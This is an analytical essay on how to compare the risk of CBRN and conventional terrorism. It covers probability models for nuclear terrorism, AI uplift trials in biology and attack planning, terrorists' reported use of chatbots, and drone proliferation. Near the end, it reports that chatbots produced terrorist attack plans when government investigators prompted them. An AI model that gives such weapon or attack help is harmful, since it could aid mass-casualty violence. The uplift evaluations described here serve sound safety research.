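When there are no past attacks to count, analysts divide an attack into steps, estimate the chance of completing each one, and multiply those chances together. Their estimates for nuclear terrorism vary enormously.

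The political scientist John Mueller is the best-known sceptic. Mueller (2010), in *Atomic Obsession*, calls terrorists' likelihood of success "vanishingly small". He counts twenty obstacles between a group and a nuclear explosion, starting with the fissile material that states guard, and notes that even odds at every one would give:

**(1/2)²⁰ ≈ 1 in a million**

Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, reached a very different figure. Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, offered a numerical example in which two groups are capable of trying, and each has a 30 per cent chance of making a serious attempt in any year. That comes to 0.6 attempts a year. An attempt has a 20 per cent chance of obtaining a weapon or the material for one, then a 40 per cent chance of producing something that works, and then a 70 per cent chance of ending in an explosion:

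- per attempt, 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 5.6 per cent
- per year, 1 − (1 − 0.056)⁰·⁶ ≈ 3.4 per cent
- per decade, 1 − (1 − 0.034)¹⁰ ≈ 29 per cent

Mueller's figure is the chance that one attempt succeeds, whereas Bunn's 29 per cent is the chance of an attack anywhere in the world over ten years. The table makes the two figures comparable. It also includes an example from Michael Levi, who wrote a book on nuclear terrorism, in which terrorists face ten obstacles and have an 80 per cent chance of overcoming each.

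| Assumption | One attempt | Six attempts, as in Bunn's decade |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty obstacles, 50% at each | 1 in a million | 6 in a million |
| Ten obstacles, 80% at each | 11% | 49% |
| Bunn's example | 5.6% | 29% |

The dispute is about the odds at each obstacle. The number of attempts explains little of it, because at Mueller's odds the world would need some 360,000 attempts in a decade to reach 29 per cent. Mueller's longer list of steps also matters little, because an analyst can divide the same plot into any number of stages. Twenty obstacles with an 87 per cent chance at each would give a figure close to Bunn's 5.6 per cent. Reasonable people could disagree over whether the chance is 50 or 87 per cent for a step that nobody has ever seen a terrorist attempt.

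Multiplying the odds also requires the obstacles to be independent, as it did in the estimates of how many Americans could misuse viruses. That is doubtful here, since skill, money and patience would help with most of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99 out of 100 groups have slightly less than a 50 per cent chance of clearing each obstacle, while the other group has a 90 per cent chance. The average chance is still about 50 per cent. But the stronger group would clear all twenty obstacles 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰), so a group picked at random would have about a 1 in 800 chance of clearing them all, more than a thousand times higher than one in a million.

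A group's odds also improve if it can retry a failed step. With two tries at each step, each at even odds, it would have a 75 per cent chance of passing each step and about a 1 in 300 chance overall. But some failures end the whole project. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in a chapter on nuclear alarmism that an armed theft of material would set off an immediate pursuit, and that any of the group's accomplices might betray it. Success at one step can therefore make the next harder, which would push the odds back towards Mueller's.

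Bunn's inputs are also open to question. He knew of three to six attempts in the previous fifteen years, which he thought implied a chance of 10 to 20 per cent a year for each group. He used 30 per cent to allow for undetected attempts. Using 15 per cent lowers the result for the decade from 29 per cent to 16. Bunn shows that halving both the odds of obtaining the material and the odds of making a working weapon would lower the 29 per cent to 8.

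He also calculates that the risk would fall to 9.4 per cent if counterterrorism removed a fifth of the groups and made the rest 40 per cent less likely to succeed. He seems to have used the yearly probability where he needed the probability per attempt. The corrected figure is about 15 per cent, so counterterrorism would still roughly halve the original risk.

No nuclear terrorist attack has taken place in the twenty years since Bunn published the example. If his estimate of 3.4 per cent a year was right, the chance of seeing no attack in that time was about one in two, so the absence of an attack neither confirms nor refutes the estimate.

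### Can anyone put a number on it?

Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, think that estimating the probability of nuclear terrorism is misleading. They found estimates of the yearly probability ranging from one in three billion, which they attribute to Mueller, to more than one in two, which they attribute to the Harvard scholar Graham Allison.

Part of that range may come from comparing estimates in different units. The Cato Institute quotes Allison as judging that an attack on America was more likely than not "in the decade ahead". An even chance over ten years is only about 7 per cent a year. One in three billion is roughly the chance of overcoming twenty obstacles with a one-in-three chance at each, which suggests that this estimate was per attempt. Even after these corrections, the estimates differ by a factor of many millions.

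Downes and Hobbs object most to multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. Engineers developed the method for machines such as nuclear reactors, whose parts fail at fairly steady rates. But terrorists change their plans when governments add a safeguard, as hijackers did after airports installed metal detectors. The analyst must also start with the probability that a group will choose a particular route, even though that choice is one of the things the model should explain.

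Downes and Hobbs call nuclear terrorism a "virtual risk", meaning that there is too little information to give it a meaningful probability, and they put an invasion by hostile aliens in the same category. That comparison goes too far, because two known groups have tried to obtain nuclear material, and governments know a good deal about where it is and how well it is protected. But Downes and Hobbs are right that the figures are opinions, not measurements. They think a model is most useful for showing where experts disagree, and the table above does that quite well. It shows that researchers who want to settle the dispute between Mueller and Bunn should study how often groups fail at particular steps.

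Polling experts hasn't solved the problem. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar asked a group of security specialists for the chance of various attacks somewhere in the world within ten years. As Johns Hopkins APL (2024), a research laboratory, reports, the average answers were 29.2 per cent for a nuclear attack, 32.6 per cent for a biological one and 30.5 per cent for a chemical one. (Bunn says the match with his own 29 per cent is a coincidence.)

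The three figures are oddly close, given that a nuclear explosion is much harder to achieve than a chemical attack and that terrorists had already used chemical weapons many times. The averages may reflect general alarm more than separate judgements about each weapon. No nuclear terrorism occurred during the decade, but there was about a seven in ten chance of that even if the 29 per cent forecast was right.

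Repeated false alarms about nuclear terrorism are a reason to discount the higher estimates of its risk. According to the Cato Institute, Allison warned in 1995 that, without a determined programme of action, there was every reason to expect nuclear terrorism against American targets before 2000. Mueller cites a scientist who in 1974 expected a deadly nuclear explosion every four or five years. However, such warnings may have led governments to improve security.

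### How a small error reverses the ranking

These disagreements matter because the comparison between weapons depends on them. In an invented example, a familiar weapon kills 1,000 people every year, while a rare one has a 0.01 per cent chance each year of killing 10 million. Expected harm is 1,000 deaths a year for both. The table shows how expected deaths change if the small probability is wrong by a factor of ten.

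| Yearly chance of the catastrophe | Expected deaths a year | Greater risk | Chance of 56 years without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 100 | Familiar weapon | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | Equal | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | Rare weapon | 94.6% |

A tenfold error in either direction reverses the ranking, and an error of that size is small for estimates of nuclear terrorism. We can't correct it from experience, because 56 years without an attack is very likely in every row of the table.

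It helps to turn the question round and ask how likely a catastrophe would have to be for its expected deaths to match those from conventional terrorism. The Institute for Economics & Peace counted 5,582 terrorism deaths in 2025, and conventional weapons caused nearly all of them. Dividing that number by the size of the catastrophe gives the break-even point:

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Yearly chance needed to match 2025 |
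|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5.6%, or 1 in 18 |
| 1 million | 0.56%, or 1 in 180 |
| 10 million | 0.056%, or 1 in 1,800 |

The first figure is slightly above the upper bound from 56 blank years. If conditions stay roughly as they have been, a weapon that could kill 100,000 people at most is therefore probably a smaller risk than guns and bombs, measured by expected deaths. For a catastrophe that kills 10 million, the record offers no such reassurance, because a yearly chance of 1 in 1,800 would almost certainly have left no trace. (Terrorism killed unusually few people in 2025. Using the peak year of 2015 would roughly double the chances in the table.)

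Bunn's model, the more worrying of the two, puts the chance of nuclear terrorism at 3.4 per cent a year. If an attack killed 100,000 people, roughly the combined toll of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombings according to the Cato Institute, that would mean about 3,400 expected deaths a year, fewer than conventional terrorism caused in 2025.

Bunn, however, measured the harm in money rather than deaths. He put the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, including some of the economic and political damage that would follow. At his estimate of the probability, the expected loss is more than $100 billion a year. Even a 1 per cent chance per decade would mean $4 billion a year. The US National Academies recognise that terrorists face considerable obstacles to obtaining a nuclear weapon, but conclude that the consequences justify continued vigilance.

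Nuclear terrorism may therefore rank below conventional terrorism by expected deaths but above it by expected cost, even when its estimated probability is the same in both rankings. The case for ranking biological weapons first depends more on deaths, because a contagious disease could spread far beyond the people it first infected. It also depends on a probability that is at least as hard to estimate as that of nuclear terrorism.

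### If the harm had no upper limit

The extreme case is a terrorist attack that ends civilisation or the human species. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) concludes that the likelihood of such an attack is "extremely low" in the near to medium term, but that one is theoretically possible.

Most CBRN attacks would fall far short of this threshold. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that even a nuclear explosion in a large city would be catastrophic but would not threaten humanity as a whole. They consider biotechnology the only existing technology that terrorists might plausibly use to create such a threat with a weapon of their own, and note that experts disagree about whether the remaining technical obstacles will last.

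They think that a few of the world's eight billion people will almost certainly want to destroy everyone. At present, however, this would be much harder for one person than for a group, and few ideologies could persuade a whole group to take part. The groups that have had such ambitions were far from able to achieve them.

An attack could also do harm on this scale indirectly, for example if governments became so preoccupied with terrorism that they neglected another danger to humanity. An attack would not need an unconventional weapon to have this effect, since the September 11 attacks changed American priorities for years. Kallenborn and Ackerman think an attack would lead to existential harm in this way only in very particular circumstances.

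Not putting a number on "extremely low" is sensible, but it leaves the ranking open. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, a yearly chance of about 1 in 1.4 million would make its expected annual deaths equal to the terrorism deaths of 2025. A reader could take "extremely low" to mean 1 in 100,000, which gives 80,000 expected deaths a year and ranks this risk far above all conventional terrorism, or one in a billion, which gives eight.

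## Has AI changed the comparison?

AI has probably made both conventional and CBRN attacks somewhat easier, but nobody has shown that it helps more with CBRN attacks. Few findings about one kind of attack have a counterpart for the other. Researchers have run experiments on how AI affects people's abilities in biology and in planning CBRN attacks, whereas the best-documented cases of real attackers using AI involve conventional weapons.

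### How researchers measure uplift

Researchers use "uplift" to mean the ability a person gains from an AI system beyond what other available sources give. A user who learns something dangerous from a chatbot gains little uplift if a library book explains it equally well.

The cheapest method is to give an AI model a written test and compare its score with that of specialists. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 did better in early 2025 than 94 per cent of expert virologists on laboratory troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Chan and colleagues report scores on the test of 43.8 per cent for the leading model and 22.1 per cent for the virologists. The test measures how well a model answers questions, but not whether a beginner would ask the right ones or could act on the answers.

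*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy could have risen from 5 to 21 per cent or from 20 to 83 per cent, as both give about this ratio. The models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so the novices were not using the models to their full ability.

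In a planning exercise, people write a plan for an imaginary attack, with or without AI, and specialists grade it. Early exercises found little evidence that AI helped. RAND compared plans from 15 teams working with or without models from the summer of 2023 and found no statistically significant difference in quality. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild improvement, which could have been due to chance.

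*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger exercise at Amazon, with 527 non-experts and a model the company had not yet released. One group had only internet search, another had the model from the start, and a third planned without the model and then used it to revise their plans. The specialists who graded the plans did not know which ones AI had helped with. Uplift counted as "material" only if the improvement was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both in the plans written with AI and in the revised ones.

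Only the radiological plans met that standard. Amazon then added protections to the model, and in a second round of testing it no longer exceeded the limits.

The specialists also rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69 per cent of the chemical cases, even though the chemical plans showed no material uplift. Perhaps people with a search engine could already plan almost as well. The standard for material uplift was also strict, so failing to meet it doesn't mean the model gave no help. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are informed guesses about what would have worked.

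People who write excellent plans may be unable to carry them out, and a model that passes an exam may not make its user competent. Chan and colleagues therefore warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from different kinds of study. The fourfold improvement in Zhang's study is not a forecast of how many more people could make a biological weapon.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

Laboratory trials give more direct evidence because participants do the physical work themselves. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and all had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. A statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

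The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together modelled a demanding procedure in virology. The staff gave them goals and a working laboratory but no instructions. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At the start, these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 was available for roughly the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days.

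Three of the five tasks formed the core of the procedure. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed an effect of AI. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have made novices far less likely to finish or more than twice as likely. If AI had doubled their odds of finishing, raising a 6.6 per cent success rate to about 12 per cent, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36 per cent of the time, by Hong's calculation.

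Hong's team had planned for much higher success rates, about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. The work as a whole was harder for beginners than almost anyone had expected, with or without AI.

The less demanding measures favour AI slightly. In a task that involved keeping cells alive, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong's team also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing how few people had finished, the team pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

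The cell task also complicates the argument about tacit knowledge. Specialists had expected the task to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without one. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

During the trial, participants who had AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. People who used AI more did no better at the cell task than people who used it less.

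The trial may overstate or understate what novices can do. It may overstate their ability because participants didn't have to find a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the tasks into a complete project. It may understate it because they couldn't study at home, and a determined person might have longer than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues say the results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from the most advanced models.

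*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller trial with a similar aim at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a routine procedure with harmless bacteria. Five used OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five used the internet alone. Three of the five with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four with AI and three without it had succeeded.

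With only ten participants, the result could easily be due to chance, and specialists helped anyone who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues call it a pilot study and say only that the results are consistent with uplift. Their observations are more informative than the totals. An earlier version of ChatGPT, which could use video and sound, kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The text-based o1 model fixed that problem, but some participants said its long answers slowed them down.

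### Was the advice bad, or did people struggle to use it?

Brent and McKelvey concluded that AI could guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. They based this on conversations with three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They judged that all three gave accurate guidance on a difficult virology procedure, and they argued that safety tests create false confidence by assuming that a lack of tacit knowledge will stop users.

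This can be reconciled with Hong's trial, in which people with newer models mostly failed, because Brent and McKelvey assessed the instructions and did not ask a beginner to follow them. They could also recognise a good answer, whereas a novice may not notice a wrong one or know what to ask next. Their conversations are decent evidence that a model could supply correct guidance, but weak evidence about how often an untrained person would get it and succeed with it.

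Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, later read the participants' conversations with the AI in Hong's trial and found that it frequently gave incorrect advice. Lack of tacit knowledge was therefore not the only thing holding the novices back, and the models' errors seem to have mattered more than was first thought. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

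A better chatbot would help novices only a little if they failed because they lacked hands-on practice, but it could help a lot if they failed because the chatbot misled them. In the second case, a trial with 2025 models would soon become a poor basis for predictions. The analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues makes that case more likely than it seemed when the trial came out. It doesn't show that novices would succeed with the newer models, because finding that out would require repeating the laboratory work.

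| Source | What it tested | AI models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Novices solving biology problems on a computer | Several | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Gupta and colleagues | Non-experts writing CBRN plans | One unreleased model | Material uplift in radiological plans only |
| Brent and McKelvey | Accuracy of the models' guidance | Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Accurate, but with no comparison group |
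| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Ten novices in a laboratory | ChatGPT o1 | 4 of 5 succeeded with AI, 3 of 5 without |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices in a laboratory | Leading models of mid-2025 | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |

Some other users of AI may be more worrying than novices. Chan and colleagues suggest that someone with basic university training in biology could gain more from AI than a complete beginner, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. An organised group could divide the work among its members. A specialist would mainly save time. Studies of beginners exclude all of these people, including specialists like the man the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters.

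Automation could also change the comparison by reducing the need for laboratory skill. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which a laboratory robot successfully carried out instructions written by an AI model. This was ordinary research in equipped laboratories, which most people can't get into. But if such robots became common, evidence about how badly beginners handle laboratory equipment would matter less.

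Even a large uplift in laboratory skill would not raise the risk of an attack by the same factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical repeat of Hong's trial that found a fivefold uplift with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That figure is only their opinion, but an increase smaller than fivefold makes sense because skill is only one of the things an attacker needs and few people want to start an epidemic.

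### Attackers who have used AI

The most detailed evidence on conventional weapons comes from Nigeria. Juelich interviewed former members of Boko Haram in the summer of 2025 and early 2026. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she held 57 interviews with 27 people, who said that both of the group's main factions had used commercial chatbots in their armed operations, including for weapons work and planning.

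Both factions had set up specialist AI units, and foreign jihadists came to train selected commanders. Ordinary fighters generally had no access and had to pass their questions to a commander or someone in the unit. Juelich's interviews are good evidence that, for at least one large group, earlier accounts were wrong to describe terrorists' use of AI as slow and mostly limited to propaganda.

Several former members thought AI had made the group deadlier, but Juelich did not measure the effect and does not claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. The foreign trainers presumably brought their own knowledge, so an improvement after their visits might have come as much from them as from the chatbots. Hong's trial is also a reason to be careful with the members' impressions, since the people without AI became increasingly sure that it would have helped them.

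The accounts are somewhat dated. ADF Magazine says the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, although HSToday dates some of the training they described to as late as 2025. Either way, they mostly described models that companies have since replaced.

Some of the group's former members were open to the idea of mass-casualty weapons, and one former commander said, "God has helped us, and so will AI." Yet the group's use of AI remained conventional. It had the interest, the accounts and trained staff, but used them to do more of what it already did. This fits the view that terrorists prefer familiar weapons, although a group fighting a rural war has particularly little use for exotic ones.

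The cases in North America involve individuals, and the evidence about them is weaker. In January 2025 a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas. According to Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, police described it as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to help build an explosive device. The driver, a serving US Army Special Forces soldier, was the only person who died. With his training, he might have managed the same thing without a chatbot, so it is unclear whether he needed ChatGPT.

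Breaking Defense also mentions a deadly school shooting in Canada in February 2026, whose perpetrator allegedly consulted ChatGPT beforehand. Again, the allegation is that the attacker used AI, which doesn't establish that it helped. A shooting requires so little technical knowledge that it is hard to say what the answers could have added. Judging their effect would require a public account of what the attacker asked and what changed as a result.

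*"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI*, a paper from ICCT, a research centre in The Hague, counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America that involved generative AI between the start of 2025 and October 2026. That is a small share of all plots, since ISD and Europol together listed 119 attacks and plots in the United States and the European Union in 2025 alone. The true share could be much higher, because the three organisations define their cases differently and investigators may not notice or disclose that a suspect used AI.

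A rise in the share of plotters who use AI would not by itself mean that AI was making attacks worse. Many people now use chatbots for everyday tasks, and some of them will be planning violence. If every plotter in 2030 uses AI, that may reflect the spread of chatbots as much as any change in terrorism. A better sign of uplift would be a rise in the success rate of attacks that used to fail for lack of knowledge.

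Safeguards have not reliably prevented misuse. According to Juelich, the US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that four leading chatbots had produced plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them.

### Three views of the balance

Peter Bergen's history of failed weapons programmes is one of the best cases for scepticism about CBRN terrorism, but he thinks AI makes that scepticism obsolete. The history partly supports him, because Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda and Islamic State all failed before chatbots could usefully answer technical questions. Their failures can't be used to predict what a similar group would achieve with a chatbot's help.

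Whether AI makes enough difference to matter depends on the weapon. A chatbot can't supply fissile material, which is the main barrier to a nuclear weapon. AI could help more with biological weapons, because the main barrier there is skill. Published trials in biology have found modest or uncertain gains, but they tested models that are now old. Bergen's position is therefore a reasonable warning about biological weapons in the next few years, but the experiments so far don't show that AI has already removed the skill barrier.

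Olvera accepts that AI makes some steps towards a biological weapon easier and cheaper, but she argues that the same help with planning and coordination also makes it easier to use bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Since all of an attacker's options have improved, biological weapons keep the disadvantages they had before. She concludes that AI "doesn't yet significantly change the calculus for someone wanting to cause harm".

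The argument doesn't apply to the rare attacker who specifically wants to cause an epidemic. It also assumes that AI helps roughly equally with each type of weapon, which nobody has tested. Gupta and colleagues found differences even among the four CBRN classes, so there is no strong reason to expect equal help across all weapons. Olvera herself thinks the comparison could change, for instance if automated laboratories reduced the competence an attacker needs.

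Ryan Brobst, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues in Breaking Defense that AI is most likely to cause harm by making conventional attacks more effective. He says incompetence and poor logistics are major reasons terrorist attacks fail, and he expects AI to reduce both problems by making information easier to find and use. Byman and Subrahmanian similarly expect the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

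The real cases make Brobst's claim about likelihood convincing. His prediction probably applies more to bombings than to shootings, which already require little skill. It also concerns only the most likely harm, which may not be the most severe.

Under any of the three views, an attacker who asks a chatbot for advice may not have to ask a colleague, who might refuse or call the police. But the company that runs the chatbot may see the request. It isn't clear which effect is larger for each type of weapon.

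### How large would the effect have to be?

The three views concern different quantities, so each can be partly right. Suppose that, before AI, a familiar weapon and a rare one each caused 1,000 expected deaths a year. The invented numbers below show what happens if AI multiplies the two risks by different amounts.

| Effect of AI | Familiar weapon | Rare weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Helps mainly with the rare weapon | 1,000 × 1.1 = 1,100 | 1,000 × 3 = 3,000 |
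| Helps equally with both | 1,000 × 1.2 = 1,200 | 1,000 × 1.2 = 1,200 |
| Helps mainly with the familiar weapon | 1,000 × 1.5 = 1,500 | 1,000 × 1.1 = 1,100 |

AI changes the ranking only if the two multipliers differ. If it helps equally with both kinds of weapon, they still rank equally, as Olvera's argument implies, but expected deaths rise by 400 a year. AI could therefore make terrorism more dangerous without changing the comparison.

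The real multipliers are unknown, but we can ask what it would take for the effects to match. If AI raised deaths from conventional terrorism by a tenth from their 2025 level, about 558 more people would die each year. A catastrophe that killed 10 million people would add the same number of expected deaths if its yearly probability rose by:

**558 ÷ 10,000,000 ≈ 0.0056 percentage points, or about 1 in 18,000**

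For a catastrophe that killed 1 million, the rise in probability would have to be about 1 in 1,800. Neither a trial of novices nor the historical record could reveal a change that small. The conventional increase would also be hard to detect, because worldwide terrorism deaths fell by 2,132 between 2024 and 2025, nearly four times the increase in this example.

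## How should the comparison set priorities?

No government can prepare separately for every possible weapon. In the RAND Corporation paper *Emerging Threats and Security Planning*, Jackson and Frelinger (2009) propose two questions for sorting new threats. The first is whether the weapon is a "niche threat", one that gives attackers an advantage over existing weapons only in special circumstances. If it is, planners can deal with it through the security they already have. The second is which of the remaining attacks people are most likely to carry out successfully, and those should get the most attention.

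The aim is to keep planners from being "pulled in many directions simultaneously" while leaving them room to learn about new dangers. A threat is too serious for the niche category if it reveals a significant new vulnerability, or if its probability or consequences are too large for planners to treat it as a smaller version of something familiar. A nuclear explosion or a contagious epidemic would be too serious, but most recorded chemical attacks would probably count as niche, because police who look for bomb plots can also look for chemical ones, and fire crews already deal with toxic spills.

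Ranking weapons by ease of execution, as in the second question, puts nuclear weapons last, although they would do some of the greatest harm. The ranking leaves out how much harm a successful attack would do. This omission matters a great deal in a choice between a bomb and an epidemic but hardly at all between two kinds of bomb. The method therefore works best for new conventional weapons, and drones are a fair test of it.

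### Drones in 2008 and 2026

In 2008 RAND published a study of drones and cruise missiles as weapons for attacks on the United States. According to DefenceTalk's *Evaluating Novel Threats to the Homeland* (2008), the researchers took the attacker's point of view and compared these weapons' benefits, costs and risks with those of vest bombs, car bombs and mortars. They concluded that drones and cruise missiles were a niche threat. SpaceNews reported that the researchers expected the price to lead most adversaries to choose cheaper weapons.

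They also advised against installing sensors and interceptors, which were expensive and could protect only very small areas. They preferred to spend the money on keeping the technology from spreading, acting against groups that sought it, and planning for recovery, which would also help against many other kinds of attack. Riki Ellison, who ran a group that campaigns for missile defence, replied that this was "not an either-or" choice, since the Pentagon had already paid to develop much of the equipment.

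Armed groups have since taken up drones very quickly. ACLED, which monitors conflicts, counts 469 non-state groups that had used drones in attacks at least once in five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025 (*What's driving conflict today*, 2025). *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones*, a Reuters investigation by Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues (2026), describes how drone use spread in the Sahel. JNIM's first recorded drone attack in Mali, in September 2023, hurt nobody. By mid-November 2026 the group had carried out 187 drone attacks, or 235 including those by its separatist allies.

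Latin America shows the same trend. The Guardian reports that drone attacks in Colombia rose from 38 in 2024 to 149 in 2025. Greater Belize Media's *Drones Are Becoming Organized Crime's Weapon of Choice Across Latin America* reports that ACLED has recorded roughly 670 armed-drone events across the region since 2018, more than 72 per cent of them between January 2025 and August 2026.

These figures are good evidence of the direction of the trend but poor evidence of the number of attacks. Colombia's defence ministry counted 333 attacks in 2025, more than twice the other figure. Kempkey and colleagues' numbers for Mexican cartels add up to about 600 attacks by mid-2023, whereas ACLED's total implies fewer than 190 events in all of Latin America from 2018 to 2024.

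The 2008 study's assumption about price is out of date, since the drones that insurgents use in Mali cost a few hundred dollars. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026), a United Nations study of Myanmar, attributes the rapid spread of drones to commercial parts, publicly available knowledge and informal networks for sharing it. War between states has also helped drones spread. Malian separatists told Reuters that Ukrainians had trained them in 2023, although Ukraine denies supporting illegal armed groups in the Sahel.

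RAND's conclusion has held up better than its assumption about price. The study concerned attacks on American soil, while most of the growth in drone attacks has been in wars and criminal conflicts abroad. Drones are especially useful in those conflicts because armies used to control the sky. In Colombia, most of the attacks have been on police, army patrols and rival groups. Fighting an army with aircraft is a special circumstance, so drones could still be a niche threat in a country at peace. But wars like that are common, and people who learn to use drones in one can use the skill elsewhere.

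A planner who calls a threat niche should record the assumption behind that judgement and check it regularly. Drones were considered a niche threat because of their price, and biological weapons still are because the necessary skill is hard to acquire.

### How governments rank the weapons

Britain is unusually open about its risk rankings. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of an internal assessment. For each risk, officials score the likelihood and impact of a "reasonable worst-case scenario" from 1 to 5. This scenario is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For malicious acts, the likelihood score covers the next two years. The scores below come from the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

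| Risk | Likelihood within two years | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attack in a public place | More than 25% | Significant (4) |
| CBRN attack, lowest-impact entry | 5–25% | Limited (2) |
| CBRN attack, middle entry | 1–5% | Significant (4) |
| CBRN attack, highest-impact entry | Below 5% | Catastrophic (5) |

Earlier editions separated CBRN attacks by scale, and the three entries probably still do. The 2023 edition put the likelihood of a larger-scale attack at 1 to 5 per cent, according to The Record.

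The table doesn't show which risk is greater. An attack in a public place is more than five times as likely as the worst CBRN attack listed, so the CBRN attack would have to do more than five times as much harm for the expected harm to be equal. It may well do that much, but a one-point difference on the impact scale doesn't measure how many times worse one event is than another.

The register excludes "highly unlikely extremes", which makes sense for hospitals and fire services because they need scenarios they can plan for. But much of the argument about CBRN terrorism concerns those extremes, so the register can't be used to show that they deserve little attention.

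Recent changes in Britain's assessments mostly concern conventional attacks. *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025), from BCI, a professional body for business continuity, described the impact of terrorism in public places as moderate that year, one step below its present rating. On 30 April 2026 the national threat level rose from "substantial" to "severe", meaning an attack is highly likely. The Cabinet Office's *UK National Threat Level raised to SEVERE* (2026) says the rise followed a stabbing in Golders Green, north London, but also reflected a longer increase in the threat from individuals and small groups.

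The UK government's view of which weapons terrorists are likely to use has been fairly steady. In *Smaller scale CBRN attacks*, a page from an earlier edition of the register, it judged terrorists more likely to use knives, vehicles or improvised explosives, but did not rule out a CBRN attack. In a more recent statement about a joint emergency exercise, it called a CBRN attack "significantly less likely than a conventional attack" but still a major threat to national security.

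Other official assessments differ in emphasis. Europol's annual report for 2026 counts attacks and arrests in the European Union, an approach that naturally draws attention to guns, knives and bombs. In the United States, a House Intelligence Committee review marking the 25th anniversary of September 11 warned of "Black Swan" risks from AI, meaning rare and unexpected disasters. Looking for such disasters draws attention to CBRN weapons. *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (Ruberry, 2026) reports some analysts' view that the jihadist movement can no longer mount an operation as sophisticated as September 11, but that advanced technology has created equally dangerous terrorist threats.

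### Fear of terrorist weapons and the Iraq War

A government's response to a rare threat can do more harm than the attacks it is meant to prevent. Peter Bergen describes how this happened in Iraq in his history in CTC Sentinel.

In the spring and summer of 2001, the CIA repeatedly warned senior officials in the Bush administration that al-Qaeda was planning a large attack. The officials were preoccupied with hostile states such as Iraq and did not take the group seriously enough. The September 11 attacks surprised them, and the anthrax letters a few weeks later seemed to show that terrorists had begun to use weapons of mass destruction. Then the CIA learned that Osama bin Laden had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist and claimed to have material for a bomb. Vice-President Dick Cheney was worried enough to travel with a full biohazard suit.

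Iraq had hidden an active weapons programme in the 1980s, so the idea that Saddam Hussein might arm al-Qaeda combined two existing fears. Bergen blames unreliable defectors and faulty assumptions for the false belief that Iraq still had such weapons in 2003. The war killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members. The invasion was meant to prevent a connection between Saddam's government and al-Qaeda, but it helped to create one by bringing some of his former officials into an alliance with al-Qaeda's members in Iraq, whose group went on to use chlorine.

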